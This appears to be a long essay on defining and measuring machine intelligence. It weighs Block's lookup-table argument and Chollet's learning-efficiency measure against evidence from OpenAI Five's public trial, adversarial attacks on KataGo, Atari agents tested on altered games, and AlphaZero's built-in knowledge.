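Block also gives a chess example, in which Jones plays two grandmasters at once, with white against one and black against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. His play looks brilliant until we find out how he does it. Chess programs contain a small piece of Block's machine, in the form of tables that list the best moves for every position with only a few pieces left.

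An obvious objection is that the machine would be too large to build. Block puts the number of conversations at around 10<sup>1500</sup>, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, since he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. That's fair for his purpose, but a match result is evidence about an actual program, and no actual program could store a table for the whole of Go.

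Block considers amending the behavioural test so that sensible behaviour counts as intelligence provided the machine avoids an exponential explosion of search. He answers that this is a condition on what happens inside the machine, so his opponents have conceded that behaviour alone isn't enough. I think he's right, and his answer also applies to the many admirers of AlphaZero who are impressed because it can't be a lookup table, since they are no longer judging by the score alone.

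A reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence. If so, a good enough performance test would reveal that lack. Changing a game's rules is an attempt at such a test, since a table of moves for one game has no entries for another.

Block's table could score well on Legg and Hutter's formula, even though the formula covers infinitely many environments. The environments' weights add up to at most 1, so a finite number of environments carries nearly all the weight. Total reward is also capped, so an agent collects nearly all of its expected reward in each environment within a finite number of moves. A large enough table could therefore come as close as we like to the score of any agent, including AIXI, the uncomputable ideal agent with the highest possible score. The same table scores almost nothing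 on Chollet's formula because it starts out with the whole solution.

But Block's argument doesn't establish the efficiency reading. His condition is about how a machine produces its replies, and a machine that learned very slowly could still reason well. He also denies that a machine's intelligence always belongs to its programmers. If they give it general mechanisms for learning and solving problems, the intelligence is the machine's own, just as ours doesn't belong to our parents.

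A programmer thought of every clever reply the conversation machine gives. Nobody at DeepMind thought of AlphaZero's moves, so AlphaZero isn't an echo in Block's sense. Deep Blue is a mixed case, because its engineers supplied a lot of chess knowledge but the machine worked out the moves. *What is Meant by AGI?* (2024) similarly explains the AI effect by saying that people look back at a solved problem and find that the developers solved it. The paper concludes that intelligence should mean the capability to learn. That conclusion is a natural response to Deep Blue, but AlphaZero already had some of that capability.

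### Objections to the efficiency measure

Nobody can compute Chollet's formula exactly. In *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'*, the programmer Kevin Lacker called its generalization difficulty "completely uncalculateable". But this is no reason to prefer the rival formula, universal intelligence. Legg and Veness (2011) concede in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that it is "only asymptotically computable" and isn't straightforward to turn into a practical test.

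Legg and Hutter have a good general defence of measures that can't be computed exactly. Mathematicians define a random sequence exactly, as one with no pattern of any kind. No finite set of tests can prove that a sequence has no pattern, so they test for the common patterns and keep the definition. Chollet likewise hopes for a computable approximation to his formula. But two researchers who approximate it differently may rank the same systems differently, and they can't run the exact formula to settle the matter, a problem that counting wins at chess avoids.

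Lacker also doubts that "priors" is a useful concept, because he doesn't think the human mind works with them. But Chollet's formula doesn't require a mind to store its knowledge in any particular form. Nobody can measure a person's priors, and Chollet's rule of matching them is meant to get around that problem.

Deciding what counts as a prior is a harder problem. Chollet says that test designers should control for built-in knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist, but not for built-in learning strategies, because those strategies "are intelligence". But his formula for priors compares the solution with the whole starting system, including its learning procedure. If a learning strategy shortens the solution, the formula counts it as a prior and lowers the system's score. He admits that the boundary between knowledge and learning strategies is fluid, so it isn't obvious how to fix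 the formula.

Another objection is that humans only look efficient because evolution trained them. Our ancestors spent hundreds of millions of years finding food and avoiding predators, and a person who picks up a video game in minutes may be using abilities inherited from them. Chollet answers that evolution is an "extremely low-bandwidth" channel. It can encode in genes only what affects survival and stays stable over very long periods, so people can't have inherited much knowledge specific to humans, let alone to video games. The size of the genome supports him, since its roughly 3 billion letters hold at most 2 bits each, or about 750 megabytes for the whole body.

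This answers part of the objection by showing that nobody inherits an opening repertoire, but a small amount of the right information can still help a lot. Chollet himself says that innate assumptions are the source of human learning ability. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) points to a better reply, which is that the definition already counts evolved skills as priors. It therefore matters how much the newborn starts with, however long evolution took to put it there.

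The same accounting should then apply to machines. Suppose researchers test how fast a heavily trained network learns a new game. If they treat its earlier training as the equivalent of evolution, the knowledge it gained counts as priors, and the value for priors can't exceed 1. If they count that training as experience instead, the value has no upper limit. Chollet avoids this choice in his basic setup by assuming that a system begins each task with only its built-in priors, though he says the setup can be extended to lifelong learning. Anyone comparing a person with a trained network has to decide when to start counting each one's experience, and the result may depend on that decision.

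Under the formula, prior knowledge also lowers a system's score. Someone who learns a card game quickly because she knows a dozen others gets less credit than a novice who learns it equally fast. This is defensible as a way to compare learners, but it's a strange result if we want to know whom to ask for help. Legg and Hutter raise the same difficulty when they ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child adapts quickly but makes mistakes that the adult would know to avoid.

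*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) objects that a definition based purely on learning efficiency assumes too much about prior knowledge and computing resources, and would encourage better learners instead of better performance on specific, meaningful tasks. Chollet would probably accept the second point, since he wants research to aim for better learners.

The same paper points out that efficiency varies with the subject and the stage of learning. For example, one chess player might reach club strength after 100 games and master strength after 10,000, while another needs 300 and 3,000. The first learns more efficiently up to club level, but the second does up to master level. Chollet's formula uses a fixed skill threshold, so the ranking depends on which threshold the evaluator picks.

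Chollet leaves computing resources out of his measure, but there is a well-developed alternative that includes them. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, the AI researcher Pei Wang defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". A program with unlimited time that played perfect chess by searching every line wouldn't show intelligence in this sense, because it would have all the resources it needed. Wang's definition shares Chollet's emphasis on adaptation and avoids the problem that Chollet's formula has with board games. In their reply, *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Crosby and Shevlin find that Wang's definition captures much of what matters. They suggest giving task success a slightly larger role, partly because that is closer to how people use the word "intelligence" for animals and human experts.

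Gurevich is milder than most of these critics. He doubts that the broad notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but thinks it hard to deny that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence. Chollet's case needs little more than this, since he allows for other definitions.

The most practically important objection is that a system's effects on the world depend on its skill. A program that designs a drug or breaks into a bank has the same effect however much training it needed. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, add that the notion of intelligence behind tests such as Chollet's ARC puzzles fails to predict how well language models answer questions, summarize texts or write code. They would instead measure generality, meaning how many tasks a system performs and how reliably.

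Chollet agrees that performance on a task is the right measure when we only want the system to do that task. He objects only to using it to judge how a system will cope with changes that its makers didn't plan for. He could add that developers train heavily for question answering and coding, so scores there partly reflect that training, and a test of learning needn't predict them. That would explain the mismatch, but he would still need evidence that efficient learners do better at tasks nobody has prepared them for.

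## Superhuman players beaten by simple strategies: OpenAI Five and KataGo

Chollet's proposed test starts by changing the game, but OpenAI Five and the Go program KataGo both lost to fairly simple strategies in the games they had trained on, with the rules unchanged. These defeats are a particular problem for the skill reading because they raise doubts about how much skill the programs' wins over champions showed.

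### OpenAI Five and the public trial

In Dota 2, two teams of five players defend bases in opposite corners of a map. Each player controls a hero, a character with its own abilities. A team wins by destroying the ancient, the main building in the other team's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and each team sees only the part of the map near its own units.

OpenAI Five learned by self-play. The latest version played against itself in 80% of its training games and against older versions in the rest. Its 45,000 years of play took ten months of real time, according to OpenAI (2019). The company had expected to need new algorithms, and was surprised that an existing one was enough when run at a much larger scale.

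On April 13, 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. They played a restricted game, with 17 of the 117 heroes and without the items that let a player control several units at once, and hand-written scripts chose the program's purchases. Chollet's figure of 16 heroes is one too few, which doesn't affect his point. OpenAI had tried to add more heroes, training the program for several weeks with up to 25. It played the new ones about as well as the top 5% of human players, but it wasn't improving fast enough to reach professional level before the match.

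Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) concede in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that beating the champions once "does not prove a broad understanding" of what human players might try. OpenAI had learned this from an earlier bot that played one-on-one. A top professional called that bot unbeatable, but visitors to a tournament played over 1,000 games against it and found three kinds of trick that worked (OpenAI, *More on Dota 2*). In one, the player repeatedly provoked the game's computer-controlled soldiers, known as creeps, until dozens were giving chase, a situation unlike any the bot had seen.

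From April 18 to 21, OpenAI let anyone play against OpenAI Five. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. That total includes 3,140 games that the human side abandoned, some of them before play had properly begun. Excluding those games lowers the win rate only slightly, to 99.0% (4,075 wins and 42 losses).

Twenty-nine teams shared the 42 human wins against OpenAI Five. One team won ten, and only three others won three in a row, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019). ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* explains how the ten-win team did it. The program was very good at large fights, so the team avoided them and attacked buildings in different parts of the map. They killed the program's creeps before they reached the team's base, because buildings are much harder to damage when no creeps are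 nearby. They used invisibility to escape, which the program handled badly. They also bought items that do extra damage to buildings, and once the ancient was exposed, they destroyed it before the program's heroes came back to defend it.

Chollet wrote that non-champion players found strategies to "reliably beat it" within days. This fairly describes the team that won ten games, but it is misleading about the trial as a whole, in which 3,164 teams never won. The winners were also highly skilled. The first win took 459 games and went to a professional team from Thailand, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*. The 115 people on winning teams had an average rating of 6,500, while OpenAI puts the top 5% of players at about 5,000. Lacker's claim in *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* that humans could beat the program after a few days'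 practice is even less accurate than Chollet's.

It's hard to say how deep the weakness went. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, said that more training wouldn't fix the scripted parts of the program, but that it could still learn to deal with invisibility. OpenAI retired the program from competition, so the ten-win team never got to try its method on an improved version. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a second version, which OpenAI trained from scratch with about a fifth of the computing power and which beat the original in over 98% of games. But the original had also learned by self-play, so the second version might still have lost to the team's method.

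### How researchers beat KataGo

The evidence from Go is much better, because researchers set out to find a weakness, measured it and then spent years trying to remove it.

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling the last empty point that the group touches. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learned by self-play much as AlphaZero did.

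Researchers froze a copy of KataGo and trained a second network, the attacker, by having it play against that copy. A self-play program normally uses its own network to predict its opponent's replies, but the attacker used KataGo's. It started out playing at random and would have lost every game to the full-strength program, so the researchers first trained it against an early, weak version of KataGo. Whenever it won often enough, they moved it on to a stronger version or let KataGo search further ahead.

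The first attacker exploited the rule that a game of Go ends when both players pass. It got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules used for computer play. The attack worked well only when KataGo played without search, and a hand-written rule against passing too early stopped it completely.

The researchers then trained a new attacker against the patched program. This attacker places a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround them. KataGo's surrounding stones join into a ring, which the attacker then surrounds from the outside. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't take them. It typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the attacker captures the ring and wins.

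Go programs' search is measured in "visits", roughly the number of positions they examine before each move. At 4,096 visits KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans, but the attacker beat it in 97% of games. At ten million visits, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72%. Training the attacker took 14% as much computing as training KataGo, but that is still about six years on a single data-centre graphics processor.

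The attacker is terrible at ordinary Go, and any reasonable amateur beats it easily. Yet it beats KataGo, which beats human professionals, so a single scale of Go skill can't rank all these players consistently.

People can also carry out the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert who co-wrote the paper, studied the attacker's games and then won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine free stones, a head start with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used the attack against KataGo and four other Go programs. It doesn't require anything near champion strength, though these wins don't show that a beginner could do it.

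### Attempts to close the hole

In December 2022 David Wu, KataGo's developer, began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the ring trick was already under way. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues gave the attacker about 50% more training, it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different version of the trick.

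Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* One was Wu's, which by then included more positions and over twice as much training on them. Another consisted of nine rounds in which KataGo trained against the latest attacker and the attacker then trained against the improved KataGo.

The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo's network is convolutional, so it builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods. Wu had suggested that it learned a local way of judging whether a group is safe, which fails for large groups. A commenter on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* had a similar suspicion, and suggested that retraining such a network only moves the weakness elsewhere. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board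 directly. The program won two of three games against professionals.

All three defences failed against newly trained attackers.

| Defended program | New attack | Defender's visits | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
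| After nine rounds | Ring, from a separate attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In a different attack, called the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't take one back, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. KataGo trained with that rule, and its network even receives a list of the moves the rule forbids.

Some of these attacks took very little computing. The gift attacker used 6% as much as the program it beat, and the separate attacker in the nine-round experiment used less than 5%. But the defences made attacks harder. That separate attacker won only 4% of games when its opponent searched 4,096 positions per move. *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary for a general audience, reports that the 65% in the first row fell to 27% at 65,536 visits.

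Since the transformer lost too, convolution can't be the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play contributes. A program that only plays copies of itself rarely encounters positions it wouldn't create, so it can keep misjudging them. They didn't test this directly, but they suggest training against a varied population of opponents as one possible remedy.

### A few bugs or a missing concept?

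*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* describes two ways to interpret the original attack. KataGo might have almost the right concepts, with one or two bugs that more training could remove. Or it might have a huge number of errors, so that someone can always train another attacker to find a new one.

Some evidence supports the first view. People had played against KataGo and studied with it since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had found these weaknesses before. Wang and colleagues also compared the network's activity on a position with a ring and on the same position with one stone changed to break the ring. The activity differed sharply in only a few channels of one late layer, and Wu's extra training had changed the same channels. This is roughly what we'd expect if the fault were confined to a small part of the network.

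But the way the defences failed suggests that KataGo was missing a concept. In the nine-round experiment, it learned to beat nearly every ring attack it had trained against, then lost to rings of a different size or with different stones inside. A human player who understands that a ring dies when its last empty point is filled can deal with all of these about equally easily. KataGo's network didn't learn this rule despite training on many rings.

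Chollet's account of generalization predicts this kind of failure. Dangerous rings were rare in self-play, so a shortcut for judging whether groups are safe would have been good enough there. KataGo is more than a lookup table and seems to have learned most of what matters in Go, but it did not learn one thing that amateurs find easy, and the gift attack suggests it may have other gaps.

A defender of the skill reading can reply that this is a flaw in how we measure skill. Matches against champions test a program against people trying to play good Go, and nobody had tested KataGo against opponents who play badly on purpose. If we count those opponents too, KataGo is less skilled than we thought, so it may also be less intelligent. This reply is reasonable, but anyone who makes it has to give up the idea that beating the world's best players is enough to show intelligence.

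### Human blind spots

Human experts have blind spots too. *OpenAI Finals* (2019), a blog post about the OG match, mentions the 3-3 invasion, a Go corner attack whose strength professionals had overlooked until programs played it. This is a milder mistake, because missing a good move didn't let weak players beat the professionals.

Nobody has ever attacked a human player the way KataGo was attacked. KataGo's attacker played against a frozen opponent that never learned from its losses, and could use the opponent's network at any time to see what it would play next. If a program could play for years against a frozen copy of a Go champion, it might well find an equally embarrassing weakness. Since we can't rule this out, the existence of a weakness in KataGo's play is, alone, weak evidence that its skill is of a different kind from a champion's.

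Play after the first few losses is better evidence. After OG lost 2-0 to OpenAI Five, its captain N0tail said that in 50 games his team would start winning "very very reliably". That was only a prediction, but the team that won ten games makes it more believable. In Go, Tseng and colleagues say that people can easily tell novices how to defend against the ring attack. By May 2024, KataGo had trained on ring positions for 17 months, and new ring attacks still beat it more often than not.

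This favours the efficiency reading, though the comparison is uneven. The novice gets an explanation in words and already knows what it means to be surrounded, while KataGo gets only positions and results. Nobody has counted how many games a person would need to work out the defence alone. Repairing a known weakness in KataGo also takes fairly little computing. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defenders.

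People seem to generalize more from a loss than KataGo does. A person who understands why they lost one ring can defend against rings in general, whereas KataGo mostly learned to defend against the kinds it had practised. Tseng and colleagues suggest letting a Go program keep learning while its opponents search for exploits. If such a program lost a few rings and then stopped losing rings of any shape, it would be learning from its mistakes the way people do.

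## Atari agents tested on altered and easier games

KataGo lost to opponents unlike any it had faced, at the same game it had trained on. In the Atari experiments, researchers instead change the game and usually test a trained agent on the altered version without letting it practise first. Such experiments began before Chollet proposed his test.

### Breakout with a raised paddle, and the console's own modes

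In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) built several altered versions of Breakout. In one, the paddle is a few pixels higher than usual, and another has a wall in the middle of the screen that the player has to aim around. They compared A3C, a leading reinforcement-learning method at the time, with their own system.

A3C learns to choose actions directly from the image. A Schema Network learns small rules of cause and effect, such as which objects bring points when the ball touches them, and plans by working backwards from a reward. These rules hold wherever the paddle is. With the paddle raised, Schema Networks averaged 41 points, compared with 36 on the standard game. A3C averaged 0.6 with the paddle raised, or 11 when the researchers added information about the objects to the image.

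This result is weaker evidence against A3C than it looks. A3C had only 200,000 frames of training, a thousandth of the usual number for Atari, and the results table has no score for it on standard Breakout. We therefore can't tell how much of the failure came from the raised paddle and how much from A3C never having learned to play well. Its scores in the raised-paddle game also varied a lot, with a standard deviation of about 20 points.

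A year later, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, tested agents on the extra modes that the original developers of many Atari games had included to keep people entertained. They trained DQN for 50 million frames (about 230 hours of play) on the default mode of four games, then tested it on nine other modes without further training. They also trained new DQN agents from scratch on each of those nine modes for just as long. The table gives average scores for five of the nine.

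| Game and mode | Trained on the default mode | Trained on this mode |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway, vehicles change speed | 15.8 | 29.9 |
| Hero, starts at level 5 | 82 | 1,425 |
| Breakout, bricks hidden until hit | 43 | 68 |
| Space Invaders, moving shields | 259 | 754 |
| Space Invaders, aliens hidden until hit | 179 | 518 |

The right-hand column is important because most of these modes are harder than the default for anyone. If we had only the left-hand column, we could blame the low scores on that. But the same algorithm did much better when it trained on the mode itself, so the modes were within its reach. (The Hero figure is shaky, since the five runs behind it differed enormously.)

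In Freeway, the player walks a chicken up the screen across lanes of traffic. Farebrother and colleagues point out that going up while avoiding the cars works in every mode. DQN doesn't seem to have learned that plan, or at least not in a form that still works when the traffic changes.

### Making the game easier

When an agent scores worse on an altered game, the new version may be harder, or the agent may not understand the game. One way to tell is to compare its score with that of a newly trained agent. Quentin Delfosse and eight colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, test agents in a simpler way, by making the game easier. A player who understands a game may still score worse when it gets harder because they aren't quick enough, but added difficulty can't explain a lower score on an easier version.

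The researchers made their variants, called HackAtari, by editing the console's memory while a game runs. An Atari game keeps its current state in memory, with separate locations for values such as the height of a paddle or the position of a car. An emulator runs the original game on a modern computer, and the researchers' software overwrites chosen locations. In Pong, repeatedly writing the same value to the location for the opponent's paddle keeps the paddle still. The same method stops the cars in Freeway, so the player only has to walk the chicken up the screen.

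Editing memory can only change what the game stores there. In Kangaroo, a climbing game, it can stop the monkeys from appearing, but it can't move the ladders, because their positions are fixed in the program. This limitation happened to suit tests on easier games, since most of the possible edits switch something off, which usually makes a game easier.

The researchers trained their agents on the ordinary games for 200 million frames, or about 926 hours of play, and then froze them. The human players got 10 to 15 minutes of practice, so the agents had between 3,700 and 5,600 times as much. The comparison between people and agents covers 15 games, with one variant of each. The paper's main text says 134 people took part, while an appendix says 128, out of 160 recruited. If each person played one game, each game had only eight or nine players, which is enough to see whether people cope with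 a variant but not to measure small differences.

People scored higher on most of the variants, as expected if the variants were easier, but the agents mostly scored lower. IMPALA, a DeepMind method that trains one network on the play of many copies running in parallel, did best among the agents that played from the screen image. It still lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games. Agents that received a list of the objects on the screen and their positions, instead of the image, lost less.

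On these 15 games, Chollet was mostly right that agents lose their superhuman performance when the rules change slightly, though IMPALA kept at least half its performance on five of the games.

IMPALA's average stayed above human level over the wider set of HackAtari variants, which favours the skill reading. This is compatible with the large drops because agents start far above human level on some Atari games. An agent that scores ten times the human reference and then loses 60% still scores four times the reference. Judged only by how well it plays, the agent is still superhuman on such a game, but the loss shows that much of its play depended on details that a person would ignore.

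### The Pong shortcut

Pong provides the clearest example of those details. Each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The opponent is a simple program that follows the ball, so its paddle is usually at about the same height as the ball. An agent can therefore work out where to put its own paddle by looking at either the ball or the opponent's paddle.

In ordinary Pong, the two methods produce nearly the same moves and points. Reinforcement learning doesn't favor either method when both earn the same reward. Which one the network learns may depend on something as minor as the paddle being bigger than the ball, and so easier to detect in a small image.

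When researchers froze the opponent in Pong, the agent started missing the ball. A person would find this version easier, since the opponent can't chase the ball. The researchers conclude that the agent had been tracking the opponent's paddle to position its own, so freezing the opponent removed the cue it relied on.

The agent's play in ordinary Pong hadn't revealed this. According to the researchers' poster for *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, the agent had a perfect score and acted consistently. Its explanation maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most influence a network's choice, also looked sensible. So the researchers needed to break the link between paddle and ball to find out which one mattered.

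The missed balls alone don't rule out another explanation. The network had rarely or never encountered a paddle that stood still while the ball moved, and an unfamiliar image can disrupt a network's output in many ways, even if it was tracking the ball before. Both explanations count against the agent, but moving the opponent's paddle up and down independently of the ball could distinguish them. An agent that uses the shortcut should follow the paddle, whereas one that is merely disrupted by the unfamiliar image should play erratically.

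The Pong result illustrates what Chollet calls generalization difficulty. The rule "match the opponent's height" is about as simple as "match the ball's height" and works about as well in training, but it fails once the opponent stops moving. KataGo's misjudgment of rings of stones may have had a similar cause.

### Frozen agents and learning people

The paper's title makes a claim about intelligence that the experiment doesn't quite support. The researchers switched off the agents' learning algorithms during the test, while the people could go on learning. A person who misses the first few balls in altered Pong can notice what went wrong and do something different, but an agent can't, however good its learning algorithm is.

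People also had the advantage of an information page that named the change, so they didn't have to discover it themselves. The agents can't read, so it's hard to see how the researchers could have told them. Still, knowing in advance that the cars will stand still makes the test easier.

In Chollet's terms, HackAtari tests the skill program, not the system that produced it. The shortcut is indirect evidence about that system, since the learning algorithm acquired it from 926 hours of Pong, but the test doesn't measure how soon more training would have removed it.

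People's freedom to learn as they played probably affects their comparison with the agents less on these variants than on harder ones. Walking across an empty road takes little learning, so people probably didn't do well on it mainly because they could learn. Comparing the agents with each person's first minute on a variant would be fairer than comparing them with longer play, because people would have had little time to adjust. The researchers could also let the agents keep training on the variant and count the frames until their performance recovers.

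A defender of the agents can also argue that they shouldn't be faulted for doing badly in altered games they were never trained to play. Training rewarded points in ordinary Pong, where the opponent never stands still, and the agent found a method that gets all the points.

That seems a fair defence of the agent's training, but not of using its score as evidence of intelligence. People practised for at most fifteen minutes and weren't preparing for variants either, yet most of them still did better when the game got easier. They presumably already knew that in a game with a ball, the ball is what matters. Such knowledge is central to explaining why people adapt so quickly, which is the subject of the section after next.

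If so, part of the gap between people and agents comes from a difference in prior knowledge, and HackAtari can't separate this from a difference in learning ability.

Human players' scores also dropped on one variant, which gives Ms. Pac-Man a new maze. The players may have begun to learn routes through the old maze during practice, or the new maze may be harder. If it is harder, the variant isn't a simplification, and a drop in an agent's score on it means much less.

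In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) concede that some changes to a game don't meaningfully test generalization. Their own software, for example, can turn a bonus into a penalty. A frozen agent can't learn from the lost points, so continuing to collect the former bonus doesn't show that it misunderstands the game. A person who couldn't learn during the test would do the same. Delfosse and colleagues recommend reporting changes to a game's appearance, dynamics and rewards separately, and keeping simplifications apart from harder variants.

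### Repeating the test on rebuilt games

JAXtari also deals with the worry that HackAtari, by overwriting a running game's memory, might produce odd effects unrelated to the intended change. Its team, which overlaps with HackAtari's, rewrote more than 45 Atari games as new code so they could change a rule in the program itself. They trained agents on 15 of these games with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method, and tested them on variants without further training.

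Scores fell on most of the variants, including some simplifications, and rarely rose. On several games, changing how objects looked made agents that played from the image fail, even though the game worked as before. The drops therefore don't depend on memory editing. The rebuilt games aren't exact copies of the originals, but agents found the same shortcuts in both versions of Kangaroo. This is a useful replication, but it covers one algorithm with three training runs per game, and a replication by a fully independent group would be more convincing.

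### What more training and better inputs change

In an early study, Farebrother and colleagues trained networks with regularization, a family of techniques that discourage a network from memorizing details. One of these techniques, dropout, switches off random parts of the network during training so that it can't rely on any single part. When the networks continued training on a new game mode, they needed considerably less practice than DQN normally does.

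So a network that fails a test with its weights frozen may still have learned something useful. It may recognize the cars and the chicken but connect them to the wrong actions, which a little practice could correct.

Kansky and colleagues ran a similar comparison on the Breakout variant with a wall. They trained Progressive Networks, an extension of A3C designed to carry knowledge from one task to the next, for 100,000 frames on ordinary Breakout and then 45,000 on the variant. The Progressive Networks needed a significant part of those 45,000 frames to learn the new layout. The Schema Networks played the variant well from the start without further learning, because their rules already applied to it.

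However, the Schema Networks received the objects already identified, and their design limited the search for causes to an object's near neighbours. Raising the paddle makes little difference to a system that uses only what is next to the ball.

*Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to HackAtari, suggests that this kind of help matters a great deal. The paper compares agents trained on 13 Atari games from lists of objects. One agent received each object's position on the screen, while another with the same network design received each object's position relative to the player. In Asterix, where the player collects objects such as cauldrons, the second agent gets the same input whenever a cauldron is five pixels to the player's right, wherever the player is on the screen. The first agent has to learn the right response again for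 each place.

They measured robustness by the share of its performance that an agent retains on a variant:

$$\varrho = \frac{r_{\text{var}} - r_{\text{min}}}{r_{\text{org}} - r_{\text{min}}}$$

Here *r*<sub>var</sub> is the score on the variant, *r*<sub>org</sub> the score on the original game and *r*<sub>min</sub> the lowest possible score. In Pong the lowest score is −21, so an agent whose score falls from 20 to −1 retains 20/41, or about 49%. On the HackAtari variants, the agent that used screen positions lost 30% of its performance and the one that used relative positions lost 4%.

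Relative positions also improved play on the original games, raising the interquartile mean of the human-normalized score from 0.54 to 1.10. An agent that played from the image reached 0.69. How well an agent plays from a list of objects therefore depends on how the list describes them.

The 4% doesn't prove that the agents now understand the games. Using relative positions guarantees that shifting the whole scene makes no difference, and Derstroff and colleagues say that their Atari results are evidence for this property only. An agent could still use the Pong shortcut, because the opponent's paddle is level with the ball whether positions are measured from the corner of the screen or from the player. The engineers also chose which object to measure from. On Chollet's account, they gave the agent a good prior, so its higher score isn't all due to better learning.

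Delfosse and colleagues suggest instead varying a game's appearance and rules at random from the start of training. This takes little computing time with their software, which can train a PPO agent on images for 100 million steps in under an hour on one graphics processor. An agent that sometimes met a motionless opponent in training would lose points by following it, so the shortcut would no longer work reliably.

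Training agents on the altered games would probably make them better players, and is worth trying for anyone who wants a robust agent. But the known variants would then be training material, so someone would still have to design secret variants, of the kind Chollet proposed, to test intelligence.

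## AlphaZero retrained for each chess variant

Most tests on altered Atari games didn't let the agents keep learning, so they couldn't show how quickly an agent would have learned the new version. DeepMind trained AlphaZero on new versions of chess, and it seems to have become very strong at all of them. But the researchers trained a new network from random weights for each version, so their results show what the training procedure can learn, not how much a network that already plays chess would have to relearn.

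### How AlphaZero learns, and what it starts with

*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) describes the two outputs of AlphaZero's network. The first is a probability for each move, which serves as an initial guess about the best one. The second is an estimate of the game's result, from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win).

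The search, called Monte Carlo tree search, improves on the first guess by running simulations. Each simulation follows a line of moves from the current position until it reaches a position that the search hasn't evaluated. It favours moves that have a high probability from the network, few tries in earlier simulations, and good results on average. The network then evaluates the new position, and the search includes the result in the averages for the moves that led there. In training, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations per move and picks each move with a probability proportional to the number of simulations that tried it.

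Suppose 600 of the 800 simulations begin with move A, 160 with B and 40 with C, which gives shares of 0.75, 0.2 and 0.05. If the network's first guess was 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, training moves it towards the search's shares. If the network estimated the result at 0.2 and the player went on to win, training also moves that estimate towards 1. The procedure does both by reducing

$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

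where *z* is the actual result, *v* the estimate, π<sub>a</sub> the share of simulations that tried move *a*, and *p*<sub>a</sub> the network's probability for it. The last term discourages large values in the network's adjustable numbers, θ.

DeepMind described this as learning *tabula rasa* ("blank slate"), with no knowledge of the game except its rules. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) lists what AlphaZero starts with. It has a perfect simulator, which applies the rules to work out the position after any sequence of moves and to score finished games. Its input is a stack of 8-by-8 grids that match the board, with a separate grid for each type of piece and extra ones for information such as castling rights. The engineers also supplied the typical number of legal moves, which sets how much randomness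 to add during training, and a maximum game length.

In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, the psychologist Gary Marcus (2018) objects to the phrase "tabula rasa". He treats cognition as a function of innate algorithms, innate formats for representing the world, innate knowledge, and experience. A true blank slate would have almost nothing in the first three categories. AlphaZero's designers built in the rules, the layout of the board, a tree search, and a convolutional network, which can recognize the same local pattern anywhere on the board. Marcus concludes that AlphaZero's success illustrates "the power of building in the right stuff to begin with."

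He's right that AlphaZero isn't a blank slate, though Silver and colleagues had already disclosed most of the items on his list. They mainly disagree about how specific the built-in parts are. The same search, network design and nearly all the same settings worked for chess, shogi and Go, even though the convolutional design suits chess less well than Go, because a pawn's options depend on its row and a queen can cross the whole board in one move. DeepMind therefore seems to have built in knowledge about board games in general, plus the rules of the one being played.

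A human beginner also gets the rules, so giving them to AlphaZero isn't unfair in itself. The simulator is a bigger advantage because it applies those rules without error thousands of times a second. However, AlphaZero's successor MuZero kept the tree search but ran it without an exact simulator, and it still matched AlphaZero at chess, so that advantage may matter less than Marcus supposed.

### What the original chess training cost

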